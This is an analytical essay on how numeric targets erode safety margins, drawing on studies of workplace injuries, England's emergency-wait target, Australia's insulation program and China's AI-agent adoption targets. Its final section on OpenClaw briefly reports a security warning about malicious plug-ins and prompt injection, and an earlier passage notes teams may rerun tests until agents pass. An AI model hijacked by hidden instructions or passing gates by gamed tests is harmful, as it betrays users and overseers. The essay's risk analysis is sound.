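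Analysts' forecasts of quarterly profit per share put a different kind of pressure on companies, because investors punish those that fall short. eBay's share price once fell 22% after the company missed the forecast by one cent, as Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel note in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), a CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of their study of workplace injuries.

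Caskey and Ozel linked injury reports from 2002 to 2011 to the firms that owned each factory, shop or warehouse. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, they had more than 35,000 yearly observations from 868 firms. They focused on firms that met the earnings forecast or beat it by no more than two cents, reasoning that many had strained to meet it. The median was 4.24 injuries per 100 employees in that group and 3.69 in the other firms. After controlling for other differences, Caskey and Ozel estimated that the injury rate was roughly 12% higher in the first group.

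They found signs of two causes. Injuries rose more where these firms had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and oversight, and where output per worker had gone up. The effect of output looks small, because 10% more output per worker went with only about 1% more injuries. Cuts to safety spending could account for more, but firms don't report that spending separately, so the researchers had to infer it from broader spending.

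The main objection is that nobody assigned firms to the group that narrowly beat analysts' forecasts. A firm might be in that group because orders surged and everyone worked overtime, and tired people get hurt even without pressure to meet a forecast. The comparison group also includes firms that narrowly missed, which were presumably under pressure too.

Caskey and Ozel's best reply is a set of cross-checks. The link between just meeting a forecast and injuries was weaker in three settings:

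- highly unionised industries, where unions negotiate and enforce safety rules;
- states where injuries raise a firm's insurance costs more;
- firms with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can cost them.

Among the firms under most pressure, injury rates were 4.8% lower in states with high insurance premiums and a little over 6% lower where unions were strong. These differences are modest, but they would arise if managers weighed safety against profit, and a surge in orders wouldn't obviously explain them.

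Other researchers have since found similar patterns. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2023 study in which injury rates were 10% higher at firms that short sellers had targeted, and a 2022 study in which firms close to their forecasts released 15% more toxins. It also describes earlier work that linked injuries to debt and tight cash flow. Financial pressure can evidently hurt workers even without a numeric threshold, so some of the harm that people blame on a target may come from the pressure behind it.

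### The four-hour target

England's target for emergency departments seems likely to cause the same problems. From 2004, hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The target was lowered to 95% in late 2010. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid about $300 for each late patient, while the average payment for treating a patient was $140. Managers who kept missing the target were likely to lose their jobs. In many departments, the computer screen changed colour as a patient approached the limit. One medical student complained that managers cared only about moving a man with a heart attack out of the department.

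The target took effect everywhere at once, and no systematic data on waits existed from before it, so there was no untreated group to compare with. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) instead used the distribution of waits in records of 24.7 million visits to 184 departments between April 2011 and March 2013.

A graph of waiting times has a large spike just before four hours. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to waits under three hours and waits over six hours and 40 minutes, where they assumed that the target made no difference. They used the curve to estimate how many patients would have had each waiting time in between without the target. The gap between the curve and the data gives the number of patients whose waits staff shortened from over four hours to under four.

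Comparisons of death rates have to account for the mix of patients, because patients who wait longer tend to be sicker. In a hypothetical example, 80% of the patients who leave just before the limit would have left then anyway, and 3% of them would die within 30 days. The target moved the other 20% forward from a later group in which 5% would die. If the target had no effect on deaths, the expected death rate in the mixed group would be 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 5% = 3.4%. If the actual rate is 3.0%, the target has reduced deaths in that group by 0.4 percentage points, or about 12%.

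With the real data, Gruber and colleagues found that the target cut waits by an average of 21 minutes for the patients it affected, and by 59 minutes for those whose waits it brought under the limit. Deaths within 30 days fell by 14% among affected patients. After a year the reduction was 3%, partly because more patients had died of other causes by then. The published version, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), also reports the 21-minute and 14% reductions.

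The target also distorted doctors' decisions. They ordered more tests and admitted more patients, many of whom then received little extra treatment. Doctors seem to have admitted these patients to meet the deadline. The target raised government payments for inpatient care by about 5%, which the researchers consider worthwhile for the lives saved.

Shorter waits, rather than extra admissions, appear to have saved those lives. Gruber and colleagues compared groups of patients for whom the target had different effects. Deaths fell most where waits fell most, but did not fall further where admissions rose more. They concede in a summary for VoxEU that this comparison is not causal. A separate study of more than five million English patients also linked longer waits to more deaths. It found one extra death for every 82 patients admitted six to eight hours after arrival, according to HealthExec's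 *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED...*.

Widespread faking of the waiting times seems unlikely, though what happened in China might lead readers to suspect it. The researchers checked the final digits of the recorded waits, which should be evenly spread if nobody tampers with them, and estimated that hospitals had miscoded fewer than 1% of waits. Almost a quarter of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011/12, which would be surprising if faking were widespread. Faking the times also wouldn't prevent deaths.

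A more worrying possibility is that staff hurried the patients who looked least likely to die, in which case the method would overstate how many lives the target saved. The researchers checked several recorded characteristics, such as age, and found little difference between the hurried patients and the rest, but doctors can notice things that aren't recorded. The method would also miss any harm to patients outside the window, for example if staff neglected people with short waits to attend to those near the limit. Gruber and colleagues present evidence against this too. The result still depends on assumptions, though the researchers tested them.

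### Why one target saved lives

Several differences could explain why this target did good. The table lists three that can be compared across all the cases.

| Setting | What the number counts | Penalty for missing it | An easy way to meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word puzzle | Words in a minute | None, or $2 lost | Tick the box anyway |
| China's ceilings | Reported deaths | Worse promotion chances | Report fewer deaths |
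| Drug review | Time to a decision | None in law | Leave questions unasked |
| Earnings forecasts | Profit per share | Fall in share price | Cut training, speed up work |
| Emergency care | Time in the department | Fines, dismissal | See patients sooner, admit the doubtful ones |

The size of the penalty doesn't explain the results. English hospitals faced about the harshest penalties on the list and produced the best outcome, while some students made false claims with no money at stake, so a quota isn't automatically more dangerous than a tracked goal.

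A target may work better when it tracks an outcome people care about, but only if those under pressure to meet it can't alter the records. A shorter wait helps someone with a heart attack, whereas an extra cent of profit does nothing for a warehouse worker. But China's ceilings counted deaths themselves, and the reporting still became unreliable.

Separate measurement of quality is a better candidate explanation. It is the remedy implied by multitask theory, and Caskey and Ozel's cross-checks support it, since injuries rose less where someone outside management counted them and made them expensive. This is probably the most useful evidence because it compares firms that faced the same kind of target. However, it doesn't explain the English case. Hospitals couldn't edit the death records, which came from the national statistics office, but they faced no fine for a death under the four-hour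 rule. Doctors presumably kept up the quality of care out of professional commitment.

The last column fits best. Pressure pushes people towards the easiest way of meeting a target, and in English hospitals the easiest ways were mostly harmless. Patients spend some of their time in an emergency department queueing, which staff can shorten without reducing care, and doctors ran more tests under the target. A doctor who was still unsure about a patient at three hours and 50 minutes could admit them, which met the target, kept the patient under observation and earned the hospital a payment.

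The FDA fits this explanation less well. It too could meet its deadline cautiously, by refusing a drug, since a refusal counts as a decision. But refusing a drug brings complaints from its maker and from patients who want it, while admitting a patient brings few complaints. A cautious option may need to cause little trouble for the person who chooses it, as well as be available. This explanation is after the fact and rests on a handful of cases that differ in many other ways, so it deserves less confidence than any of the individual findings.

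### What carries over to software agents

None of these studies examined an adoption target for a new technology, so their effect sizes don't transfer. For example, forecasts were associated with 12% more injuries, but that doesn't mean a usage quota would cause 12% more agent failures.

The near-miss pattern probably transfers, because it appeared among students with $2 at stake and seems to have appeared among Chinese officials with careers at stake. Companies can also test for it easily. If a company wants 80% usage, and twelve teams report between 80% and 82% while only two report between 78% and 80%, somebody should check how the twelve measure usage. At a release gate, test scores that cluster just above the pass mark suggest that teams rerun or reinterpret tests until they pass. Most companies also have the records to repeat Carpenter and colleagues' comparison on their own launches,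 by checking whether agents that went live in the last week before a deadline needed more emergency fixes than the rest.

The finding about easy options also applies to AI agents. An agent that hands a doubtful case to a person is doing roughly what an English doctor did by admitting a patient. If the company counts that case towards its usage figure, the team can be cautious and still meet the target.

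The benefit of the four-hour target is much harder to transfer to AI adoption. The target made trained staff do familiar work sooner, and patients gained from the speed. An adoption target shifts work to a system whose reliability is still uncertain. The hospital result is a fair analogy only where people suffer from waiting and the agent has already proved reliable, as when a backlog of benefit claims is given to an agent that has passed a long trial on similar claims.

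The injuries Caskey and Ozel studied also happened one at a time, across thousands of workplaces, so slightly less training meant a somewhat higher injury rate. A faulty update to an agent can reach every customer on the same day. A company could therefore reduce its testing for a year, see no rise in failures, and then have many at once.

On the other hand, software is easier to recall than a drug, because a company can switch off an agent within minutes of deciding to. But that decision can come late. Merck's arthritis drug Vioxx won approval in 1999, and reports of heart attacks began soon afterwards. Merck dismissed the early reports as anecdotes, so it didn't withdraw the drug until 2004, by which time US pharmacists had filled more than 80 million prescriptions. A team that needs to keep its usage figure above 80% has a reason to dismiss early reports too.

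## Past rollouts driven by numeric targets

The studies discussed so far mostly concern people doing familiar work under pressure. Large public rollouts are closer to the adoption of AI agents, because newcomers take on risky work to meet an announced target. Australia's Home Insulation Program of 2009–10 is the best documented. Casey (2024), in *Analysing policy success and failure in Australia*, counts at least eight inquiries into it, including four coroners' inquests, a national audit and a Royal Commission, which is Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry.

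### 2.2 million ceilings

In late January 2009, as the financial crisis spread, the Australian prime minister's department asked two environment officials to design and cost a national ceiling insulation scheme. According to *The Best Laid Plans* (Padula, 2017), a teaching case that draws on the Royal Commission's report, they had a holiday weekend to do it and were not to consult the industry. They recommended a five-year rollout, region by region, through large contractors who would train their own workers. This would have let them test the scheme in one region and fix any problems before going national.

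On 3 February Prime Minister Kevin Rudd announced that the government would insulate up to 2.2 million homes within two and a half years and create an estimated 9,800 jobs. Households could claim up to A$1,600 straight away, and the main phase would start on 1 July.

The industry was insulating about 70,000 existing homes a year. The announced figure works out at 880,000 a year, more than 12 times as many. Even the five-year plan would have required about six times the usual number.

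Accounts differ on what happened to that plan. The Australian National Audit Office's *Home Insulation Program* (2010) records that the government did not accept a five-year rollout because it would not stimulate the economy fast enough. Padula reports that the proposal apparently never reached the ministers' meeting.

The 2.2 million figure set the scale of the scheme but probably wasn't the main source of pressure. Nobody's pay depended on it, and the rollout soon ran ahead of the pace it implied, with about 1.1 million roofs insulated in roughly a year. At the peak, demand was almost two and a half times what the department had expected. Officials felt they couldn't change the 1 July start date or the aim of creating jobs quickly, so the scheme is better evidence about deadlines than about percentage targets.

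### Warnings before anyone died

At the first industry meeting, on 18 February 2009, Peter Ruz, a manufacturer's representative, said that three people had electrocuted themselves under a similar scheme in New Zealand. Most of those present strongly recommended compulsory training, according to the Queensland state coroner's *Inquest into the deaths of Matthew James Fuller, Rueben Kelly Barnes* (Barnes, 2013). Ruz emailed the department the next day to explain the danger. Installers staple reflective foil to the roof timbers, and if a metal staple pierces a live cable, the whole sheet can become live because foil conducts electricity.

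In March the electrical contractors' association wrote to the environment minister, Peter Garrett, that insulation installers were covering light fittings, which can start fires. The department did not invite the association to its next meeting on training. On 3 April a technical workshop recorded a "high likelihood of catastrophic consequences (death or serious injury)" and called for a risk assessment of the installation process, but Barnes found no evidence that anyone did one.

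The department hired a consultant to draw up a risk register, and by April the register listed 18 extreme or high risks. But the consultant thought that installers' safety was not a risk to the federal government, and she relied on officials to tell her what to include. Kevin Keeffe, who ran the program, thought she was doing a complete assessment. None of the registers presented at the inquest specifically addressed the danger of electrocution to installers.

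The right warnings are easy to pick out afterwards, but a risk assessment of the installation process would have cost little, and the department's own workshop had asked for one. In early 2009 the same officials were also hearing about price rises, fraud, shortages of materials and job losses when the money ran out, and rival manufacturers were criticising each other's products. Keeffe said he had asked the manufacturers to set this competition aside, while Ruz remembered being told not to "rock the boat".

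Some officials wanted more time. Mike Mrdak, who coordinated the government's stimulus projects, recalled asking Senator Mark Arbib several times in March about an extension. Arbib did not remember the request.

### How the safeguards went

On 31 March, three months before the main phase, Mrdak and a colleague proposed dropping the regional contractors because tendering would take too long and using them might shut out small firms. Under the new plan, any registered installer could find customers directly, and the government would pay the installer instead of reimbursing the householder. Keeffe called it a "fait accompli", although Mrdak and his colleague remembered the meeting somewhat differently.

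The change removed two checks. Large contractors would have had to train their workers and meet safety terms to keep their contracts. Householders who had paid up front also had some reason to look at the work before claiming their money back, whereas most now paid nothing and could not easily inspect a roof space. Casey quotes the Royal Commission as calling the new model "to a significant extent the cause of later failures".

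The department had also intended every installer to have insulation training. In April the government decided that only supervisors needed to prove their competence, which they could do with experience or a trade qualification instead of a course. Everyone else needed only a general construction safety induction. Keeffe told the inquest that the aim was to get people into work very quickly. Officials assumed that a supervisor would be on site, but they never defined supervision. Supervisors often dropped installers at the house and came back at the end of the job.

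In February, officials had considered the New Zealand deaths and concluded that the risk didn't apply in Australia, because those victims had been untrained and unsupervised, while Australian installers would be trained and supervised. That argument was reasonable at the time, but it no longer held once the government dropped compulsory training. The department does not seem to have reconsidered the risk.

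The training council had two months to produce its materials, and for the first time it skipped the usual national endorsement. Its booklet warned that stapling foil to ceiling joists carried a high risk of electrocution, but installers couldn't download it until 12 August, six weeks into the main phase. The department's notices to installers first linked to the booklet on 26 October.

The department had planned to rely on audits to catch bad work, but most auditing did not begin until mid-August. By then, Queensland's electrical safety regulator had received reports, on consecutive days, of two installers who got shocks when staples hit cables.

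### The four installers

Matthew Fuller, 25, died on 14 October 2009 while laying foil, 12 days after starting the job. Rueben Barnes, 16, died on 18 November while laying fibreglass, three weeks after starting. Mitchell Sweeney, 22, died on 4 February 2010 while laying foil. All three were electrocuted in Queensland houses where nobody had turned off the power. The fourth worker died of heat exhaustion, according to Climate Control News' *Insulation program represents a litany of failures*. SBS's *Insulation report shows 'dysfunction'* names him as Marcus Wilson.

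Training might have saved some of them, but Sweeney had completed an insulation course four months before he died. Architecture & Design's *Safety improved for insulation installations* reported that the government had banned metal staples for foil by the start of November. Yet Barnes found that metal staples were being used in both of the deaths involving foil, including Sweeney's. By then the program had registered more than 10,000 installers, and emailing them a rule was a weak way to change how they worked.

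After Fuller's death the government tightened the rules. From December every job needed a formal risk assessment. The government banned foil in early February 2010, required every installer to show minimum competence by 12 February, and ended the program on 19 February.

Four men died in about 1.1 million installations, or one death per 275,000. The pre-2009 industry would have taken about four years to do that many jobs, so even several years without a death would not show that it was safer per job. The argument that haste led to the deaths depends on how the men died. The dangers were known, and someone had proposed a precaution against most of them.

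### What the inquiries blamed

The national auditors concluded that the department's focus on economic stimulus had overridden the risk management expected in such a program. Federal inspectors had checked 13,808 roofs by March 2010 and found deficiencies in about 29%, from minor faults to serious safety problems. Inspectors chose some of those roofs because they looked suspicious, so the share among all insulated roofs was probably lower. The government expected to spend A$424 million on inspections and repairs, on top of the A$1.45 billion it had spent on insulation. The auditors also cited estimates that the program had created 6,000 to 10,000 jobs, close to the number promised, although the jobs ended early.

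The Royal Commission, under the barrister Ian Hanger, reported in 2014. Farnsworth (2014), in *Royal Commission Says Home Insulation Program Was Poorly Planned And Poorly Implemented*, lists its seven failings:

- The aims of insulating homes and stimulating the economy conflicted.
- The environment department was not equipped for a program of this size.
- The government identified the risk to installers very late.
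- It allowed an unsuitable and dangerous product, reflective foil.
- It relaxed the training requirements.
- It had no robust audit system until after the first death.
- It relied on the states and employers to enforce workplace safety.

Hanger called the causes "multifactorial" and wrote that it was impossible to isolate one error, but he also wrote that the program failed because of the insistence on undue speed. Both can be true if haste caused most of the other failings, which is also how Casey interprets the evidence. Haste could have had this effect because training, contracts and audits all take time to set up.

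Menadue's *The Royal Commission into the Home Insulation Program* disputes that the federal government was to blame, arguing that the states were responsible for safety whatever Hanger said. Employers did have a legal duty to protect their workers, and the states enforced it. But state agencies had told the federal department in April 2009 that a program of this scale would increase the risk of poor work by unskilled labour, so federal officials had reason to doubt that the existing system would cope.

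The Royal Commission's report is also open to a political objection, because Rudd's opponents had won office by the time the Commission began and had an interest in unflattering findings. But the auditors had criticised the haste four years earlier, while Rudd's own party was in government.

### Did insulation cause more fires?

The program was also linked to 224 fires, 30 of which caused structural damage, according to a news report archived by News Sniffer. The official count of fire incidents included smouldering and charring. Whether this was a bad record depends on what it is compared with.

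Defenders pointed out that insulation had caused about 85 fires a year when the industry was doing 65,000 installations a year. Crikey compared this with 197 fires from 1.21 million installations during the program. By these figures, the rate fell eightfold, from 131 fires per 100,000 installations to 16. But the comparison is biased in the program's favor, because many of the earlier fires must have been in homes insulated years before.

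A fairer comparison separates new insulation from old. The figures below come from data gathered by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The first row comes from the researcher Scott Steel's analysis, reported in Independent Australia's *HIP Royal Commission submission Part 5*, and the second from a government statement quoted in Grog's Gamut (2011).

| Age of the insulation | Fires per 100,000 homes a year, before the program | Fires per 100,000 homes a year, under the program |
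|---|---|---|
| Under 12 months | 47.3 | 13.9 |
| 12 months or more | 2.4 | 2.5 |

At 47.3 fires per 100,000 installations, the old industry's 65,000 new installations would cause about 31 fires a year, well under half of the 85. On these figures, the risk from new insulation fell by about 70%, while the risk from older insulation barely changed.

Senator Simon Birmingham, speaking for the opposition in 2011, replied that the low figure for the program's homes came only after 150,000 inspections. This is a good objection to the 2.5 figure, since inspectors had found and fixed dangerous roofs by then. It is weaker against the 13.9 figure. By August 2010 officials had counted 207 fires, but inspectors had visited only about 70,000 of the 1.1 million homes. Inspectors presumably went to the riskiest homes first, but that seems unlikely to explain most of the fall.

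The fire rate per new installation probably fell, but the total number of fires rose for a while because there were so many more installations. Public anger was mostly about the total. Both figures matter for a large rollout, because an AI agent that fails half as often as its predecessor but does 20 times as much work will cause 10 times as many failures.

### Gas heating, hospital records and steel

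In August 2017 China's environment ministry called for more than three million households in Beijing, Tianjin and 26 other northern cities to switch from coal to gas or electric heating by the end of October. Officials faced discipline if their areas left tasks unfinished, and more senior officials were held responsible if inspectors found more unfinished tasks. Local governments removed coal stoves quickly, but gas supplies and pipelines could not keep up with demand. Some homes had no heating when winter came, and pupils at a school in Hebei province had lessons outside because it was warmer in the sun.

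On 4 December the ministry told the 28 cities that places where the conversion was unfinished could keep burning coal. Later plans based the number of conversions on how much gas was available. The campaign helped clean up the region's air, so its goal was sensible. The mistake was to remove the old system before the new one worked. The target rewarded this because a household could count as converted before anyone knew whether there would be enough gas for it.

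A 2009 US law gave hospitals extra payments if they adopted certified electronic health record systems and made "meaningful use" of them. From 2015, Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, paid less to hospitals that did not. To show meaningful use, hospitals had to meet numeric thresholds, such as a minimum share of patients whose drugs a doctor had ordered by computer. The share of general hospitals with at least a basic system rose from about 9% in 2008 to 84% in 2015.

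Much of that rise was due to the payments. *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (Adler-Milstein and Jha, 2017) compared hospitals eligible for the payments with ineligible ones. Adoption among eligible hospitals rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments began and by 14.2 points a year afterward. Among ineligible hospitals, the yearly rise went from 0.1 to 3.3 points.

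Safety improved much more slowly than adoption. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems From 2009 to 2018* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) analysed results from a test in which hospital staff enter drug orders for invented patients into their own system. The orders are of kinds that have injured or killed real people, and the test records whether the system warns the doctor. The average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018, when about a third of the dangerous orders still went through without a warning.

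That doesn't mean the payments made patients less safe. A paper chart gives no warnings, so a hospital that moved from paper to a system that catches two-thirds of such orders gained something, although computers also introduce new errors that the test doesn't cover. Hospitals also chose whether to take the test, and those that did may be more careful than average. The reasonable criticism is that the government paid for use rather than for passing a test like this one, even though the test already existed.

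The steel campaign of China's Great Leap Forward is an extreme case of pursuing a numeric target without regard to quality. In August 1958 the leadership set out to double steel output within the year, from 5.35 million to 10.7 million tonnes. Tens of millions of people, many of them farmers, built small furnaces and melted down tools and cooking pots. The government announced output of 11.08 million tonnes, but about three million tonnes were useless. Local officials who doubted the figures risked political punishment, a stronger form of the pressure officials later faced under the death ceilings.

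The campaign also took workers away from the harvest. Li and Yang (2005), in *The Great Leap Forward*, attributed about a third of the collapse in grain output to the diversion of labour and other resources from farming, and more than a quarter to the state taking too much grain from farmers. Estimates of deaths in the famine range from about 15 million to 45 million. A dictatorship that punished bad news is a poor guide to how an ordinary company will handle a usage target. But a usage target can have the same counting problem as the target of 10.7 million tonnes of steel, which counted a tonne of scrap the same as a tonne of good steel.

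### Rollouts that went well

Between 1967 and 1977, engineers converted the appliances of about 13 million British customers to natural gas, area by area. The new gas was free of the carbon monoxide that had made the old supply poisonous. But Britain also held official inquiries into gas safety in 1970 and 1977, the second after a series of explosions. Old iron mains probably contributed more to the explosions than the pace of conversion did, but the two causes are hard to separate.

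Two schemes from the same years as Australia's insulation program make better comparisons. In one, also Australian, the government sent installers to fit digital set-top boxes, and antennas where necessary, for pensioners, carers and people with disabilities as the country switched off analogue television. The deadline was firm, because people who missed it would lose television reception. The scheme converted about 330,000 households on time and on budget, with complaints from fewer than 1.5% and no deaths or serious injuries.

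Casey attributes this success mainly to two design choices. The department started with a pilot in one country town, Mildura, in mid-2010 and left the big cities until 2013, revising its contracts along the way. It also used head contractors to manage the installers, which was similar to the original plan for the insulation program. Officials controlled demand by choosing when to send invitation letters.

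However, Casey worked on the scheme and acknowledges that luck played a part. The first contracts did not require formal training and included little on installer safety, because officials wrote them before the first insulation death. The department tightened the terms from April 2010, after all four deaths. Even then, a compliance check found workers on a roof with no safety equipment. The pace was also much slower, at under 100,000 homes a year compared with about a million. The scheme is good evidence that a fixed deadline can be safe if work starts early and on a small scale, but not that a rushed rollout can be safe.

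New Zealand's scheme is even closer to Australia's, since it also subsidised home insulation in response to the financial crisis. *Government failure and success* (Preval, Ombler and colleagues, 2019) reports that it beat its agreed targets and time frames and improved people's health, so ambitious targets alone don't explain the Australian failure. New Zealand excluded foil, partly because of the three deaths in 2007 that Australian officials had decided were not relevant. Both successful schemes therefore drew on lessons from earlier deaths, which a rollout of something new may not have.

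### Comparing the cases

| Rollout | The number | Penalty for missing it | Who could stop the work | Part of the margin cut | Harm | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian insulation | 2.2 million homes in 2.5 years | None on individuals | Federal ministers | Training, supervision, time for a pilot | Four deaths, 224 fires | Stricter rules, then closure after a year |
| Chinese gas heating | 3 million households by October 2017 | Discipline for officials | Environment ministry | Coal stoves as a backup | Cold homes and schools | Coal allowed again within weeks of the cold |
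| US hospital records | Thresholds for computer use | Lost payments, later lower Medicare rates | Each hospital | Testing of drug warnings | Missed warnings in tests; effect on patients unclear | Slow improvement over a decade |
| Chinese steel | 10.7 million tonnes in 1958 | Political punishment | Party leadership | Quality checks, labour for the harvest | Useless steel, contribution to famine | Retreat only after mass deaths |
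| Australian set-top boxes | Every eligible household that applied, before switch-off | Pensioners without television | The department, region by region | Little, though early safety terms were weak | No deaths or serious injuries | Stricter contracts from April 2010 |

The penalty for missing a target again predicts harm poorly. The insulation program led to four deaths, even though nobody faced a personal penalty for missing its target. American hospitals had a lot of money at stake and probably did some good.

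The rollouts also differed in whether anyone could slow them without ending them, which is a more promising pattern. The television department could delay a region's letters, and a hospital could postpone its new system, though it would lose some money. The insulation department had no such control, because any householder could call any registered installer, who could submit unlimited claims. When claims overwhelmed the department in November 2009, it could add rules or ask ministers to close the program. A company would face a similar choice if it gave every employee an agent on the same day and had no way to limit what the agents do.

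Harms also seem to be corrected faster when they are easier to see. People notice a cold classroom the same day, and the Chinese ministry reversed itself almost at once. A missing drug warning goes unnoticed unless someone tests for it, and hospitals took ten years to improve by 12 percentage points.

These patterns come from a handful of cases, and, like Rasmussen's set of accidents, the sample is biased towards failures. A disaster is investigated by coroners, auditors and a Royal Commission with the power to demand documents, while a rollout that goes well gets very little scrutiny. The set-top-box scheme had no academic study until Casey, who had worked on it, wrote one. Inquiries can show in detail how a margin disappeared, but not how often a numeric target leads to that.

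## Government targets for AI agents

China's target for AI agents has no clear unit to count, unlike Australia's insulation program, whose progress ministers could track by the number of roofs insulated. This makes it hard to tell how much pressure the target puts on anyone.

### One figure for phones and agents

The "AI+" Opinions from China's cabinet (State Council, 2025) cover almost every industry for the next ten years. Their target is for combined adoption of smart devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. They include no separate target for agents and no figures for safety.

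The State Council's Chinese text, 国务院 (2025), simply lists results for 2027, including a rate above 70%, without the "will" or "expected to" of the English versions. CSET's translation uses "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030, but the Chinese term (应用普及率) is the same for both years. The translation also omits 等 ("and the like") after "agents", so other applications may count too. An official of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, called the figure a "phased target" in the agency's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). So it is a target rather than a forecast, but nobody has defined what it measures.

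Combining devices and agents in one figure makes this worse. In a hypothetical town of 100 adults, 70 own an AI phone, and three of those 70 also use an agent at work. The town's rate is 70% if either one is enough to count, 36.5% if the two separate rates are averaged, and 3% if a person needs both. The State Council's list of new devices includes cars, phones, computers, robots, home appliances and wearables. If owning a device is enough to count, people who replace old phones could meet the target without any firm handing a task to an agent.

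The State Council also wants better "application trial-and-error and fault tolerance management systems". In Chinese administration, fault tolerance usually means that superiors are lenient with an official who tried something new in good faith and failed. This could help safety, because an official who won't lose a career over a failed pilot has less reason to hide the failure. It could also harm safety, because the official may accept a less reliable agent than the public needs. Suppose a success is worth 1 to both the public and the official, while a failure is a loss of 99 for the public but only 4 for the forgiven official. By the break-even formula, the public needs an agent that is right 99% of the time, but the official needs only 80%.

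On security, the State Council asks for advance risk assessment, monitoring and emergency response, and wants AI applications to be "compliant, transparent, and trustworthy". But an agent doesn't have to pass any test before it launches or counts towards the 70%. The State Council wants AI to enter government work in a "safe, steady, and orderly fashion", and medicine in an orderly one. For finance, law and transport, where mistakes can also do serious harm, it calls for "widespread application" of devices and agents without similar words of caution.

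### Binding and expected indicators

Since 2006, China's five-year plans have divided their targets into expected and binding indicators. Expected indicators are results the government hopes markets will mostly deliver, while binding indicators are commitments it must meet with its own money and powers. The central government usually divides a binding target among the provinces, which divide it among cities and counties, and each level scores the officials below it. On a few matters, failure can cancel out an official's good results on everything else.

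China's plan for 2006–10 set a binding goal of cutting the energy used per unit of GDP by about 20%. Some local governments had still not met their share of the goal in late 2010, so they cut off electricity to factories and some homes. Some of the factories then ran diesel generators, which saved no energy. Officials were under similar pressure in 2017, when they faced discipline over unfinished gas-heating conversions.

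The 70% figure most resembles an expected indicator, because the State Council gave no province a share of the total, attached no penalty, and told regions to "tailor implementation to local conditions". The State Council did not label the figure, since those labels are used in the tables of five-year plans. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, is to coordinate the work.

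The figure could still cause harm. Economic growth is an expected indicator too, and local officials competed over it for decades because it helped their careers. In 2017 the governor of Liaoning province admitted that local governments there had faked fiscal and economic data for years. The effect of a target depends on which numbers superiors look at when they decide on promotions, and an unofficial ranking can matter as much as a formal one.

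### Is the target already met?

China is already past 70% by one official figure, but that figure covers only key industries and includes AI of every kind, even systems that only forecast demand or inspect parts. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), published on 1 December, cites NDRC data showing that the "overall penetration rate" of AI in those industries has exceeded 80%. It is unclear what this rate measures. It might be the share of firms that use AI, or the share of industries in which at least a few firms do.

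A count of agents gives a very different impression from the penetration rate. TechNode's *China's active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026) cites an estimate from September that China had 4.95 million active agents, or about one for every 280 of its 1.4 billion people. Even 197 million would be only about one for every seven people in 2030, the year the penetration rate is supposed to pass 90%.

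This doesn't show that the 80% is false, because one agent can serve thousands of customers, so the number of agents isn't a share of users either. User figures fall somewhere in between. Doubao, ByteDance's AI assistant, has more than 382 million monthly users, or about 27% of China's population, according to *十条举措让智能体更“能干”* (2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报). But many of those people may only chat with it.

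Because these measures differ so much, an official who wants to report success can choose one that shows it. The pressure could grow if the government settles on a stricter count. In May 2026 regulators announced plans to develop an evaluation indicator system for agents and to set up platforms where agents would register with digital identities. The government could use a register to count the agents running in each district. The register would also help investigators trace an agent that had caused harm, so it could be good for safety even if ranking districts by their counts were not.

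### Targets for manufacturing and software

The manufacturing plan sets its targets in clearer units. *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, issued by the industry ministry (MIIT) and other agencies, has appendices on deploying large models in industries such as aerospace, drugs, semiconductors and software, with considerable emphasis on agents. Its goals for 2027 include 1,000 high-level industrial agents, 500 typical application scenarios and 100 high-quality industrial datasets.

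China's target of 1,000 "high-level" agents puts less pressure on the safety margin than a percentage target would. A country with so many factories can find 1,000 places where an agent works well, whereas a high percentage target eventually requires using agents for tasks that people had good reason to withhold from them. The number may even be too low, since one industrial platform in Beijing has already produced more than 1,200 agents, according to 科技日报. The target's effect on safety then depends on how "high-level" is defined. Developers have more reason to test their agents if the label requires a low failure rate than if a demonstration at a trade fair is enough.

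The State Council wants software firms to restructure their products around AI, and Beijing's city government is offering funding for this. Its ten measures for agents, announced in autumn 2026, provide support of up to 30 million yuan (a little over $4 million) for qualifying projects, including AI upgrades of software. The measures also provide for shared security testing, including test ranges where developers can attack their own agents. Subsidising this is sensible, because a small firm that couldn't otherwise afford weeks of testing may be able to afford it on a public range. The city has so far promised only to explore graded supervision of agents.

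### The OpenClaw rush

The clearest case of Chinese officials pushing agents faster than security experts liked involved OpenClaw in March 2026. OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that can book flights, organise email and operate a person's computer. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, had released it the previous November. Baptista reports in *Chinese tech hubs promote OpenClaw AI agent despite security warnings* that a set-up session held by the technology company Tencent in Shenzhen drew children and retirees as well as developers.

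On Saturday 7 March, Shenzhen's Longgang district published draft measures to build an industry around OpenClaw. High-tech zones in Wuxi and Hefei and the city of Changshu followed, and then districts of Hangzhou and Nanjing. *China's OpenClaw push* (Cheng, 2026), an analysis for the consultancy Sinolytics, reports that all six drafts came out within a week. Longgang and Hefei offered up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) in subsidies and financing to companies that built notable OpenClaw applications. They also promised free computing and cheap offices to "one-person companies", in which a single founder uses agents instead of staff. Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan for projects in manufacturing technology, such as robots and automated inspection.

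Regulators had already raised concerns about OpenClaw's access to personal data. On 10 March, according to Caixin Global's *Business Brief (March 11)* (2026), the national computer emergency team formally warned that OpenClaw has extensive permissions on the user's machine and weak default settings, so an attacker could take full control of it. The team cited cases of operating errors, malicious plug-ins and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads.

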